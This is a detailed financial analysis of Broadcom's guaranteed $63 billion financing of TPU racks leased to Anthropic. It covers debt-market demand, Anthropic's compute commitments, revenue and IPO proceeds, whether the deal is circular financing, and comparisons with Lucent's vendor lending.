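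Banks also limit how much they lend to any one borrower. US law generally bars a national bank from lending one borrower more than 15% of the bank's capital, unless the excess is secured by readily marketable collateral, and banks' own limits are usually tighter. The SPV is a new borrower with no other loans, but a careful bank would also count this loan towards its limits for Broadcom, the guarantor, and Anthropic, the tenant. 董 describes only a general shortage of room for new loans, so it is uncertain how much these limits mattered.

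The shortage reflects how much AI companies have borrowed. By late October, AI-related financing worldwide had passed $455 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg figures that 董 cites. The October deal equals about a seventh of that. In May, Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026) reported that Alphabet alone was about to bring its borrowing to nearly $60 billion, in currencies from the Swiss franc to the yen. The $300 billion and $455 billion totals may not be comparable, but if both count the same kinds of debt from the start of the year, borrowing slowed from about $67 billion a month to less than $30 billion a month after May. That would fit Bloomberg's report that asset managers were becoming less willing to add AI debt.

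A bank can resell its loans only if investors are able to buy them, and bond funds usually cap their holdings in one company or industry. When a technology company issues a very large bond, a fund must sell something else to buy it, and the AI bonds the fund already owns may fall in price. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists said AI borrowing was straining investors' portfolios because it would continue for years and companies gave little warning of it.

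AI debt also depends on only a few sources of income. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, said there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies", presumably Anthropic and OpenAI, earning enough to support all the financing. If an investor has lent to five data centers, several of those loans may depend on the same tenant.

### What investors bought and what they refused

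While Morgan Stanley was arranging the October deal, it was also trying to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data center run by Lambda, a startup that rents out AI computing power. Fund managers told the Journal that the bank had roughly doubled the yield on offer and still found few buyers. The bond sale is less than 1% of the size of the October senior loans.

Yet Lambda had no such trouble with a larger loan that closed on 1 October. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*, reports that Lambda borrowed $1 billion at a fixed rate of 6.78% to buy AI servers. Moody's rated the loan Baa1, which is investment grade and one step below Broadcom's A3. The servers will go to two customers with investment-grade ratings, and the lenders can rely more on those customers' contracts than on Lambda.

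The senior loans in the October deal have more in common with that $1 billion loan, since a highly rated company stands behind them too. The comparison suggests that the banks can sell them if the price is right. But 6.78% is a full percentage point more than most of the guaranteed debt in the June deal pays, and if investors now expect that much for investment-grade chip debt, June's 5.75% is too low a guide to what they will want in 2027. (Part of the gap must reflect Broadcom's stronger credit.)

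The market for the junior debt is more difficult. MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article from 24 October, puts this year's sales of junk bonds (those rated below investment grade) for US data centers at $37 billion, more than four times the 2025 total. Their yields had reached double digits, and debt tied to the riskier AI companies was falling in price.

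Having a well-known customer did not always make data center debt easy to sell. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer bond investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* reports that debt for a data center linked to the trading firm Jane Street also did poorly.

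At least $9 billion of the October junior debt still had no named lender when the parties announced the deal. If investors wanted 10% for it instead of June's 8.5%, the SPV would owe an extra $135 million of interest in the first year, which it could probably afford. A greater danger is that buyers would stay away at any reasonable rate, as they did from the Lambda bond.

### Whether Apollo had sold the June debt

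The June deal should be the best guide to demand for Broadcom-backed chip debt, but accounts conflict on how well it sold. The Journal reported that Apollo had not sold all of the debt to other investors by late October. An Apollo spokesperson replied that the firm had finished distributing all of it.

In July, banks including Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were trading the first parts of the debt at quoted prices of 100 to 100.5 cents on the dollar, or face value and slightly above, as 金融界's *博通(AVGO.US)创纪录350亿美元AI融资落地* (2026) reports. These prices suggested that the sale was going well, but the SPV had drawn only a little of the debt by then, so they did not prove that buyers wanted the rest. Apollo was also still offering the debt to institutions itself, about six weeks after the deal had closed with roughly half placed.

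Both sides may be describing the same facts. Athene bought some of the notes to keep. Apollo could say it had finished distributing the debt once it had sold all it wanted to sell, while a rival might count whatever Apollo's own companies still held as unsold. The Journal's sources are unnamed, and some may work for banks that compete with Apollo. Apollo also has a reason to deny the claim, because it would find its next deal harder to sell if investors thought it was stuck with the last one. But its denial is specific, and a false one could cause it trouble with its own shareholders.

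### The bond sale planned for 2027

The banks plan to turn about half of their senior loans into bonds, starting as early as the first quarter of 2027. Presumably the SPV will issue the bonds and use the money to repay the banks. Bloomberg put the sale at about $21 billion and the Journal at about $22 billion. The figures may differ only because Bloomberg started from $42 billion in senior loans and the Journal from $43.5 billion.

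The banks want to sell the bonds in the US market for investment-grade corporate debt, which is far larger than the market for private loans. The bonds would run for about five years and repay their principal in instalments, whereas most corporate bonds repay it all on the last day. With five equal yearly payments at 6% interest, an investor would wait an average of 3.1 years for each dollar of principal. The shorter wait lowers the investor's risk, but it makes the bonds less attractive to life insurers, many of which want to lend for decades.

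According to the Journal, the banks will wait for Broadcom to deliver chips before they sell the loans. Until then, the SPV has no racks to offer as collateral and collects no rent. Delivery in stages also suits bank loans better than bonds, because banks can lend the money as each batch of racks arrives, while bond investors normally provide it all upfront.

This makes a $21 billion sale in the first quarter look ambitious. If the SPV drew its loans in 16 equal monthly stages from January, as in the June plan, it would have borrowed only about $8 billion of senior debt by the end of March. A larger bond would leave it paying interest on idle cash. Broadcom may deliver faster, or the banks may sell the bonds in several parts. Bloomberg reported that the size and timing of the sale would depend on market conditions.

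### What the rate cap could cost the banks

In return for Tan's higher rate, the banks promised to cap it. The cap protects the SPV, and through it probably Anthropic or Broadcom, by leaving the banks with the risk that borrowing becomes more expensive before the bond sale.

Suppose the cap is 6%, an invented figure a little above June's 5.75%, and the banks sell $21 billion of bonds that repay in five equal yearly payments. At 6%, each payment is about $4.99 billion. If investors want a yield of 7% by the time of the sale, they will work out what those payments are worth to them at 7%:

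4.99 ÷ 1.07 + 4.99 ÷ 1.07² + 4.99 ÷ 1.07³ + 4.99 ÷ 1.07⁴ + 4.99 ÷ 1.07⁵ ≈ $20.44 billion

The SPV owes the banks $21 billion but cannot offer investors more than 6% interest. The bonds therefore sell for $20.44 billion, and the banks lose the other $0.56 billion.

| Yield that investors want | Price per $100 of bonds | Banks' loss on $21 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6% or less | $100.00 | $0 |
| 6.5% | $98.65 | $0.28 billion |
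| 7% | $97.34 | $0.56 billion |
| 8% | $94.79 | $1.10 billion |

Repayment in instalments keeps these losses down. If the SPV instead paid only interest for five years and then repaid the whole $21 billion, a rise in yields to 7% would cost the banks $0.86 billion. The banks also earn fees for arranging the loans, and a fee of 1%, or $210 million, would cover the loss until yields reached almost 6.4%. But if yields fell to 5%, the SPV would probably issue bonds at that rate, so the banks would have no gains to offset their losses when yields rise.

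Yields could pass the cap if interest rates rise generally or if investors demand a larger premium for AI debt. A bank can insure itself against higher rates fairly cheaply, with derivatives that pay out when rates rise, but a larger premium is much harder to insure against. The Lambda bond shows how far that premium can move for a weak borrower, though Broadcom's guarantee should make it steadier here.

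The Journal expected that if rates rose sharply, some banks would keep their loans rather than sell them at a loss. They would collect interest, with Broadcom guaranteeing the principal, and the SPV would repay them within a few years. But the loans would tie up capital in the meantime, leaving those banks less room to lend for Broadcom's next financing.

### After the announcement

By early December 2026, the banks did not appear to have announced a rating or price for the bonds, or named any other banks that had joined the senior loans. Blackstone also did not appear to have announced buyers for the rest of the junior debt. That would make sense if the junior lenders are waiting for Anthropic's IPO, which was still pending in mid-November.

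Blackstone had trouble selling other AI debt that month. QTS, a data center operator it backs, cut a planned sale from about $800 million to $300 million, Bloomberg reported on 13 November, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026). Some investors thought the yield was too low. Others had little room for more because they had already bought similar debt from QTS several times. The part that QTS placed with investors, $100 million for seven years, pays 2.45 percentage points over the benchmark rate, compared with 1 point over Treasuries for the safest layer of the June deal.

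Blackstone could have raised the full $800 million by paying more, but it preferred to borrow less. The SPV in the October deal can't borrow less as easily, because a smaller loan would leave some of Broadcom's racks without a buyer.

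## The deal within Anthropic's computing plans and its ability to pay

At the June deal's price of a little under $35 billion per gigawatt, the October deal would give Anthropic somewhat more than 1.8 GW of capacity. The true figure could well be lower. The June racks began arriving in mid-2026, while Anthropic described its 2027 capacity as next-generation TPUs. A newer chip usually does more work with the same electricity, so Broadcom can charge more per gigawatt and still offer the customer better value. Some of the $63 billion may also go to fees and interest during the delivery period.

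| Price per gigawatt | Capacity that $63 billion buys | Share of the 3.5 GW agreed in April |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion (if the June deal covers 1.1 GW) | 2.0 GW | 56% |
| $35 billion | 1.8 GW | 51% |
| $42 billion (20% dearer) | 1.5 GW | 43% |
| $49 billion (40% dearer) | 1.3 GW | 37% |

Anthropic's May 2026 funding announcement, carried by the Singaporean state investor GIC, gave a larger figure for its TPU plans, 5 GW of next-generation capacity agreed with Google and Broadcom. It also listed up to 5 GW from Amazon. The 1.5 GW beyond Broadcom's 3.5 GW may be capacity Google will rent out from its own data centers. At June's price, the October deal covers a little over a third of the 5 GW of TPUs and less than a fifth of the two agreements' combined 10 GW.

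The SPV's estimated rent is about 60% of the $125.2 billion TPU lease, but Forlini writes that the $125.2 billion excludes interest. If so, it is better to compare the lease with the $63 billion borrowed, which is about half of the $125.2 billion.

### What else Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's largest commitments with named suppliers are mostly for rented cloud capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft under the S-1 amendment of 2 November. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the agreements with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out Nvidia chips. The sum for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda is Kahn's $475 billion cloud total minus the commitments to the four larger suppliers.

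| Supplier | Commitment | Until | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | A serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | A serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | A serious breach, or capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
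| Nscale and Lambda | About $85 billion | Not known | Depends partly on the suppliers' own financing and leases |
| TPU lease | $125.2 billion | Five years from the start | None known |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The three cloud minimums total $276.2 billion. Sean spreads each one evenly over its contract and gets about $34 billion a year.

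Anthropic is also reserving data centers of its own through its Anthropic Direct program. Partners find the land and power, build the sites and run them, and Anthropic fills them with leased chips. The October racks are presumably for these sites. Anthropic's commitments totaled $900.9 billion by 10 November, and the suppliers in the table account for at most about $607 billion of that, leaving at least about $294 billion. Much of the remainder is probably for buildings and electricity, for which companies commonly sign 15- or 20-year contracts.

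Anthropic may not spend all of this money. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier getting its own financing, a site or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. That leaves about $680 billion in firmer commitments.

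### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's computing plans range from $145 billion to $900.9 billion because writers added up different categories at different times. The lowest comes from the investment firm InterCapital, which used information available when Anthropic was still valued at $965 billion. InterCapital counted up to $45 billion for SpaceX, well under half of the later SpaceX figure, and apparently had no price for the TPUs.

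The S-1 of 26 October described many contracts but left the overall total blank, so several people estimated it. Forlini's estimate was $542 billion to $567 billion. It combined $417 billion of computing deals starting in 2026 and 2027 with $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity arriving between 2028 and 2031. She described the $125.2 billion lease separately, so her total probably excludes it.

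Kahn put the figure at up to $750 billion on the same day. His figure of $475 billion for cloud purchases, the $125.2 billion lease and the upper estimate of $150 billion for the later TPUs add up to $750.2 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave roughly $800 billion. He may have reached his figure by adding the cloud purchases to the $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of June, which gives $796 billion. Those leases are easy to leave out because a lease is not a debt on the balance sheet until it begins.

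Anthropic gave the missing total on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports it as $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The updated total is the best single figure because it comes from the company and includes leases that have not started.

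Even this total excludes the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, because the payments depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver and at what price. Zinner and Sean both estimate those payments at $125 billion to $150 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts the estimated payments outside the total at $150 billion to $175 billion, perhaps because it counts another contract. Either estimate brings Anthropic's plans to more than $1 trillion. The October deal's estimated rent is about 8% of the $900.9 billion.

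### When the payments fall due

Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, the schedule looks like this:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
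| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's computing bill will therefore be highest from 2028 to 2030, when the company will also be paying most of its rent on the October racks. If the racks arrive in 16 equal monthly batches from January 2027, Anthropic will pay the SPV only about $3.5 billion by the end of September 2027. The rent then climbs to an estimated $15.2 billion a year, around 13% of the average annual bill up to 2030.

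The first-year figure probably understates what Anthropic will spend. The 2 November amendment gives a slightly lower total, $69.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributed $45.8 billion of that to firm long-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional or terminable ones, which leaves about $20 billion. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all its capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, so the remaining $20 billion is close to what Anthropic would owe if it gave notice as early as it could and left in April and May 2027. If it kept the SpaceX chips until September, it would pay perhaps $15 billion more.

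### Revenue, costs and losses

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was slightly more than the $16.3 billion it took in during the whole first half. The table uses quarterly figures from the amended S-1, as reported by Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors. The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures, and the first-quarter computing cost is approximate.

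| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | -$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | -$0.6 billion |

Computing cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Zinner. A year later it cost 55% of revenue, because sales grew much faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had committed to in advance. In the third quarter, demand exceeded this long-term capacity, so Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from just over $2 to $1.72, Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a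 $63bn chip deal*. Dina also cites TechCrunch's view that the drop is more likely a blip than a lasting problem.

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included two noncash expenses, $2 billion for a program that matches employees' donations and $1.1 billion for pay in shares. Without them, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. It reported that 15% as its adjusted margin, down from 19% in the second quarter. Paying employees in shares dilutes existing shareholders but doesn't use cash that Anthropic needs for rent.

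Anthropic's net loss in the first half was $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, through which Anthropic had borrowed from investors including Amazon. As Anthropic's shares rose in value, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

Suppose a company owes a $1 billion note that its holder can exchange for a fixed number of shares. If the shares become ten times as valuable, the note is worth $10 billion, and the company reports a $9 billion loss. Existing shareholders bear that loss, since the noteholder ends up with a more valuable stake. The company pays no cash, so a landlord has little reason to worry about getting the rent.

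The same kind of charge made up most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. These losses should shrink now that notes have converted into shares in the IPO. (They have nothing to do with the Broadcom notes.)

Cash is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its rent. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half at $3.9 billion, presumably from operations. It had raised $141 billion from investors in total and still had about $131 billion. By Sean's count, it held $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of September, and could borrow another $14.8 billion under a credit line. Almost all of the cash and investments came from investors, and Anthropic has not yet shown that it can build up such sums from its own business.

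### What the share sale changed

The IPO raised much more than Anthropic had proposed in mid-November. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above the proposed range, and that price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Trading began on 19 November and the sale closed the next day. Anthropic received $91.6 billion before expenses from the public offering and $26 billion from seven companies that bought non-voting shares privately at the same price (Anthropic, 2026).

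*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's proceeds from the sale, after costs, at about $117 billion. About $12.5 billion of that came from Google and AMD, which had already agreed to provide the money later under certain conditions, so the sale raised about $105 billion that Anthropic could not otherwise have drawn on. Broadcom, another private buyer, put in about $1 billion.

The proceeds, added to the cash and investments Anthropic held in September, would give it about $249 billion, not counting what it has earned or spent since. This is three and a half times what it owes in the first 12 months, and more than three times the estimated rent on the October racks over the whole lease. The junior lenders gain the most. They had reportedly been waiting for the IPO, and no longer have that reason to hold back.

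Anthropic has not set the money aside for them, though. It plans to use the money for general corporate purposes, including computing, and can spend it on new chips, research or acquisitions. All three banks behind the senior loans, including Morgan Stanley, helped sell the shares, so a missed rent payment would also embarrass them with the clients who bought the stock.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

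Anthropic had little revenue under contract relative to these fixed bills. Kahn reports that at the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet provided. That is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace and about 15% of the payments due in the first year. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

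Customers have so far increased their spending, even though they are free to leave. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between those quarters, according to Nolan. Businesses can often switch easily to a rival's model, so competition could lower prices further even as usage rises.

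Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower rates to business customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts make its revenue safer, but it earns less from each unit of computing.

Cape Fear Advisors outlined two scenarios for Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months from October 2026. Revenue would be $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing, or $193.6 billion if every quarter matches the third quarter's growth rate. The $70.7 billion of commitments would take up 87% of revenue in the first scenario and 37% in the second. Anthropic could cover its costs for a year even in the first scenario, but it would have to draw about $7 billion from its reserves, because its other cash costs were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $18 billion a year.

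The commitments are harder to pay in the later years. If revenue stopped growing and stayed at the third quarter's pace of $67.8 billion a year, Anthropic would have about $50 billion a year left for computing after its other cash costs. It would fall short of its computing commitments by about $21 billion in the first year and by nearly $68 billion a year from October 2027. The next table shows when its cash and investments would run out, with and without the $117 billion, if it paid every commitment on the schedule above, bought no other computing and raised no new money.

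| Yearly revenue | Money runs out without the share sale | With the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter pace) | Summer 2028 | Late summer 2029 |
| $68 billion (the third-quarter pace) | Spring 2029 | After the end of 2030 |
| $136 billion (twice the third-quarter pace) | Not before 2031 | Not before 2031 |

In the middle row, the share sale matters a great deal to the October lenders because it would let Anthropic keep paying until most of the debt on the October racks was repaid. Without the sale, Anthropic would have run out of money in early 2029, close to the point at which a default could cost Broadcom the most. In either case, Anthropic would be in serious trouble long before it ran out of money, because suppliers and investors would see the shortfall coming.

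The table may overstate Anthropic's obligations, because some of the conditional capacity may never arrive, and Anthropic would then owe nothing for it. It also overstates Anthropic's ability to pay, because a company that stopped growing would probably have to cut its prices and might have to outbid rivals to keep its researchers.

To cover its commitments from revenue, Anthropic needs to take in about $135 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, twice its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Two more quarters of 47% growth would be enough. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so it could plausibly double again over a year or more, but the lenders' money depends on growth that isn't certain.

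### The case for committing early

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended early commitments at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. According to EconoTimes, he argued that Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, a level it would expect to exceed about nine times in ten.

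The third quarter of 2026 supports the first half of his argument, since Anthropic had too little long-term capacity and paid heavily for short-term capacity instead. If long-term contracts had provided the same $5 billion of computing for 30% less (an invented figure), Anthropic would have saved $1.5 billion and made an operating profit. The October racks may replace some of this short-term capacity, in which case only part of their rent will be an additional cost.

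It is less clear whether Anthropic has kept to the cautious rule, which Amodei described before the company signed its current agreements with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. To follow the rule now, Anthropic would need to forecast revenue of about $135 billion a year from late 2027 even in a pessimistic case, unless it plans to pay some of its bills from its reserves. With $249 billion it could do so for some time, but relying on investors' money to survive a bad outcome is riskier than being able to pay the bills from sales.

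Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops. At full delivery, SpaceX's chips cost about $37 billion a year, more than twice the estimated rent on all the October racks, and Anthropic can give them up on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end. Anthropic has no known right to return Broadcom's racks.

SpaceX can also give notice. If it did so early in 2027, perhaps because another customer offered more, Anthropic could lose much of its capacity, and the revenue it brings in, before most of the October racks arrived.

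## Is it circular financing? The objection and the replies

Critics call the October deal circular financing, meaning that a supplier's money or credit comes back to it as sales. Broadcom sells the racks, guarantees most of the debt that pays for them, and has agreed to lend Anthropic money for part of its rent. 董 also counts $20 billion that Google has promised Anthropic, and says the money moves in a closed loop among the companies.

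A sale normally shows that the customer can pay, or has convinced a lender with no stake in the sale that it will be able to. The banks in the October deal are lending largely on Broadcom's credit, so their loans are weaker evidence of demand for Broadcom's chips. Broadcom can report most of the price as revenue when it hands over the racks, but its guarantee lasts about five years longer. Higher sales lift its share price and make its next guarantee more believable. They also make it harder for Broadcom to stop giving guarantees, because it might lose the sales that depend on them. It could therefore be tempted to continue even if Anthropic's prospects got worse.

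The named critics stress different concerns. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co, who called AI financing a concentrated bet on two companies, worries mainly that so many lenders rely on the same few tenants. In KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research sees Broadcom's support as a cost of competing with Nvidia, which he says is committing "a massive amount of its balance sheet". Writing about the June deal in The Information, Campbell and Pau considered the same tactic a bigger gamble for Broadcom because Nvidia is richer.

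### Following the money

A finance professor at Boston College, cited in *The $750 Billion Loop*, defines circular financing more narrowly, as a company lending a customer the money to buy the company's own goods. Only part of what Broadcom has offered Anthropic fits that definition.

| Money or promise | Amount | Whose cash pays Broadcom | Circular in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SPV's loans | $63 billion | Banks, Blackstone and other lenders | No |
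| Broadcom's guarantee of the senior loans | Up to about $43.5 billion | Nobody's, since it pays out only after a default | No, but Broadcom's credit supports the sale |
| The Broadcom notes | Up to $42 billion | Nobody's, unless a financing partner takes over the notes | Yes |
| Broadcom's purchase of Anthropic shares in the IPO | About $1 billion | Broadcom's own, if Anthropic spends it on Broadcom's racks | Yes, to that extent |

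None of the money in the October deal originally comes from Broadcom. For every $100 of racks, the banks lend about $69 and the junior lenders about $31. The SPV pays the $100 to Broadcom, which uses much of it to pay its own suppliers. Over five years, Anthropic pays the SPV roughly $121 in rent, by the earlier estimate, and the lenders get back their $100 with interest.

A default would change this. In the poor early sale described above, Broadcom would pay the senior lenders about $30 for every $100 of racks it had sold. Broadcom has made a real sale for cash, but its guarantee works much like a promise to refund part of the price if the customer fails.

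The notes are different because when Anthropic pays $100 of rent with a note, Broadcom is in effect lending it $100 and collecting the same $100 as rent. Broadcom gets paid only if Anthropic later repays the note or Anthropic's shares are worth enough.

This strictly circular part is small so far. Anthropic had probably issued no notes by mid-November, and it probably cannot use them to pay the SPV in the October deal. If Anthropic used all $42 billion of the notes evenly over five years, they would cover $8.4 billion of rent a year, less than 4% of the AI revenue Broadcom projects for fiscal 2028.

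Some of Anthropic's other suppliers have arrangements with it that are closer to circular financing. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, each available when Anthropic reaches a target for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Google's $20 billion depends partly on revenue targets and partly on conditions in agreements with other computing suppliers, and Google may reduce it by up to $10 billion after buying shares in the IPO. 董 is right that such promises should be considered, but they are not part of the $63 billion.

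### What Broadcom stands to gain

Broadcom projects AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. The two chip financings for Anthropic could supply about $66 billion, or 57%, of the fiscal 2027 figure. This estimate assumes that Broadcom delivers each set of racks in 16 equal monthly batches, starting in July 2026 for the June racks and January 2027 for the October racks. Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, so ten batches of the October racks, worth about $39 billion, would fall in fiscal 2027, along with about $26 billion of the June racks.

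Broadcom guarantees 69% of the October financing and 87% of the June debt. On these assumptions, lenders relying on Broadcom's credit would pay for about $50 billion of racks in fiscal 2027, or 43% of the company's projected AI revenue. The actual share will be lower if deliveries start slowly or if some of the borrowed money goes to fees. Even so, the guarantees matter far more to Broadcom's sales than the notes do.

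Broadcom's target for the following year, fiscal 2028, is harder to meet. The last six batches of October racks would bring in only about $24 billion, a tenth of the target, so Broadcom needs more than $200 billion of other AI sales. Google can pay for its own chips, but Broadcom will probably have to help finance younger companies' orders. In August, Techzine's *Broadcom is working on an AI financing package* noted that Broadcom indirectly enlarges the market for its own hardware by arranging capital with investors.

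Broadcom's desire to sell more chips does not make the sales false, since every supplier that offers credit has the same motive. But Broadcom is a poor judge of how much credit is safe, because it can report a sale within weeks, while a bad guarantee may take years to show up as a loss.

### Have outsiders really tested the deal?

Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the October deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth", according to Broadcom. Jon Gray of Blackstone sees "an enormous opportunity to finance compute capacity at scale". Both men were announcing their own transaction, so Blackstone's commitment of $9 billion that Broadcom does not guarantee is better evidence than their statements.

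Lenders had also backed Anthropic when it was much smaller. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt for the June racks and the data centers that will house them. The racks and data centers are part of a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the debt before that revenue jumped. Lenders still charged for risk when a supplier provided backing. At Lake Mariner, one of the data center sites, the $3.2 billion of debt carries a 7.75% interest rate even though Google has promised conditional support for the rent.

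The banks' hesitation in October also supports the defenders. Tan had to offer a higher rate and stronger protection to persuade some of the lenders to stay, which would be unnecessary in a closed loop.

Critics can answer that, because of Broadcom's guarantee, the banks mostly priced the risk that Broadcom would fail, rather than the risk that Anthropic would. In the June deal, investors lent $4.5 billion without that guarantee, or 13% of the debt. In the October deal, the unguaranteed share will be about 31% if the SPV finds all the junior lenders it wants, but Blackstone's commitment alone is only 14% of the $63 billion. Outside investors have therefore been willing to risk money on Anthropic's credit, but much less than the headline $63 billion.

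### Where the rent comes from

If Anthropic pays the rent with money from Claude customers, the loans don't depend on Broadcom. This reply is strong because Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the SPV is likely to need in a whole year. By contrast, a startup with no sales would have to keep borrowing from its supplier.

But the same revenue must also cover Anthropic's other commitments, and it would have to roughly double to do so. Some of it also comes from companies that supply or finance Anthropic. Zinner notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or their products. Without figures for those purchases, it is impossible to say how much revenue Anthropic would keep if its suppliers cut back.

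For the first year or two, Anthropic might pay the rent with shareholders' money rather than customer revenue. It raised about $117 billion in its share sale, nearly all of it from investors other than Broadcom. That makes the financing less circular, but it also delays the point at which Anthropic must cover the rent from customer revenue alone.

The racks give lenders a second source of repayment, as airliners do for aircraft lenders, but wrong-way risk probably makes this protection weakest when lenders need it most.

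### How ordinary vendor financing works

Suppliers of expensive equipment have long lent to their customers. Caterpillar and Deere own finance companies that lend to buyers of their machines, and Boeing has financed airliners for airlines that could not easily borrow elsewhere. Manufacturers have also promised to support the resale value of aircraft, so a promise like Broadcom's is not suspicious in itself.

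The comparison is weaker on the details. An airliner can fly for more than 20 years, and when one airline fails, others usually want its planes. Leasing companies and appraisers track the price of each model. Deere lends to many farmers, mostly in small amounts, so it can estimate from experience how many will stop paying each year. Broadcom's two guarantees, by contrast, depend on one tenant and on equipment with almost no resale history.

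Machinery makers also have bad years when their customers do. When crop prices fall, farmers miss payments and stop buying tractors, and used tractors lose value. Deere prepares by setting aside money for losses and limiting how much it finances for each buyer. Broadcom has the thick layer of junior debt to protect it, but it cannot limit its exposure to Anthropic in the same way while Anthropic is about to become its largest customer for AI chips.

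### Lucent's loans to telecom companies

The best-known failure of vendor financing took place around 2000. Telecom equipment makers had lent money to new phone companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) compares those loans with Nvidia's support for its customers. Lucent, the largest North American equipment maker, had committed $8.1 billion, Nortel had extended $3.1 billion, and Cisco had promised $2.4 billion.

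These new companies were building rival networks in the same cities and needed more money to keep going. Investors stopped providing it in early 2001, and 47 of the companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Lucent had agreed to lend one of them, WinStar, $2 billion. After Lucent refused to lend a last $90 million, WinStar filed for bankruptcy and Lucent wrote off $700 million. In all, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad customer loans in 2001 and 2002, or 43% of what it had committed.

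Lost sales hurt Lucent far more than bad loans did. Its yearly revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002 because the customers it had financed were gone and the healthier ones had stopped expanding.

The table compares these figures with Broadcom's. Tunguz's Nvidia figures date from October 2025. Broadcom's annualized revenue is four times its August-quarter revenue, and its annualized cash flow is twice its cash flow for the six months to May.

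| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2025 | Broadcom, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | $8.1 billion | $110 billion | Up to $114.5 billion |
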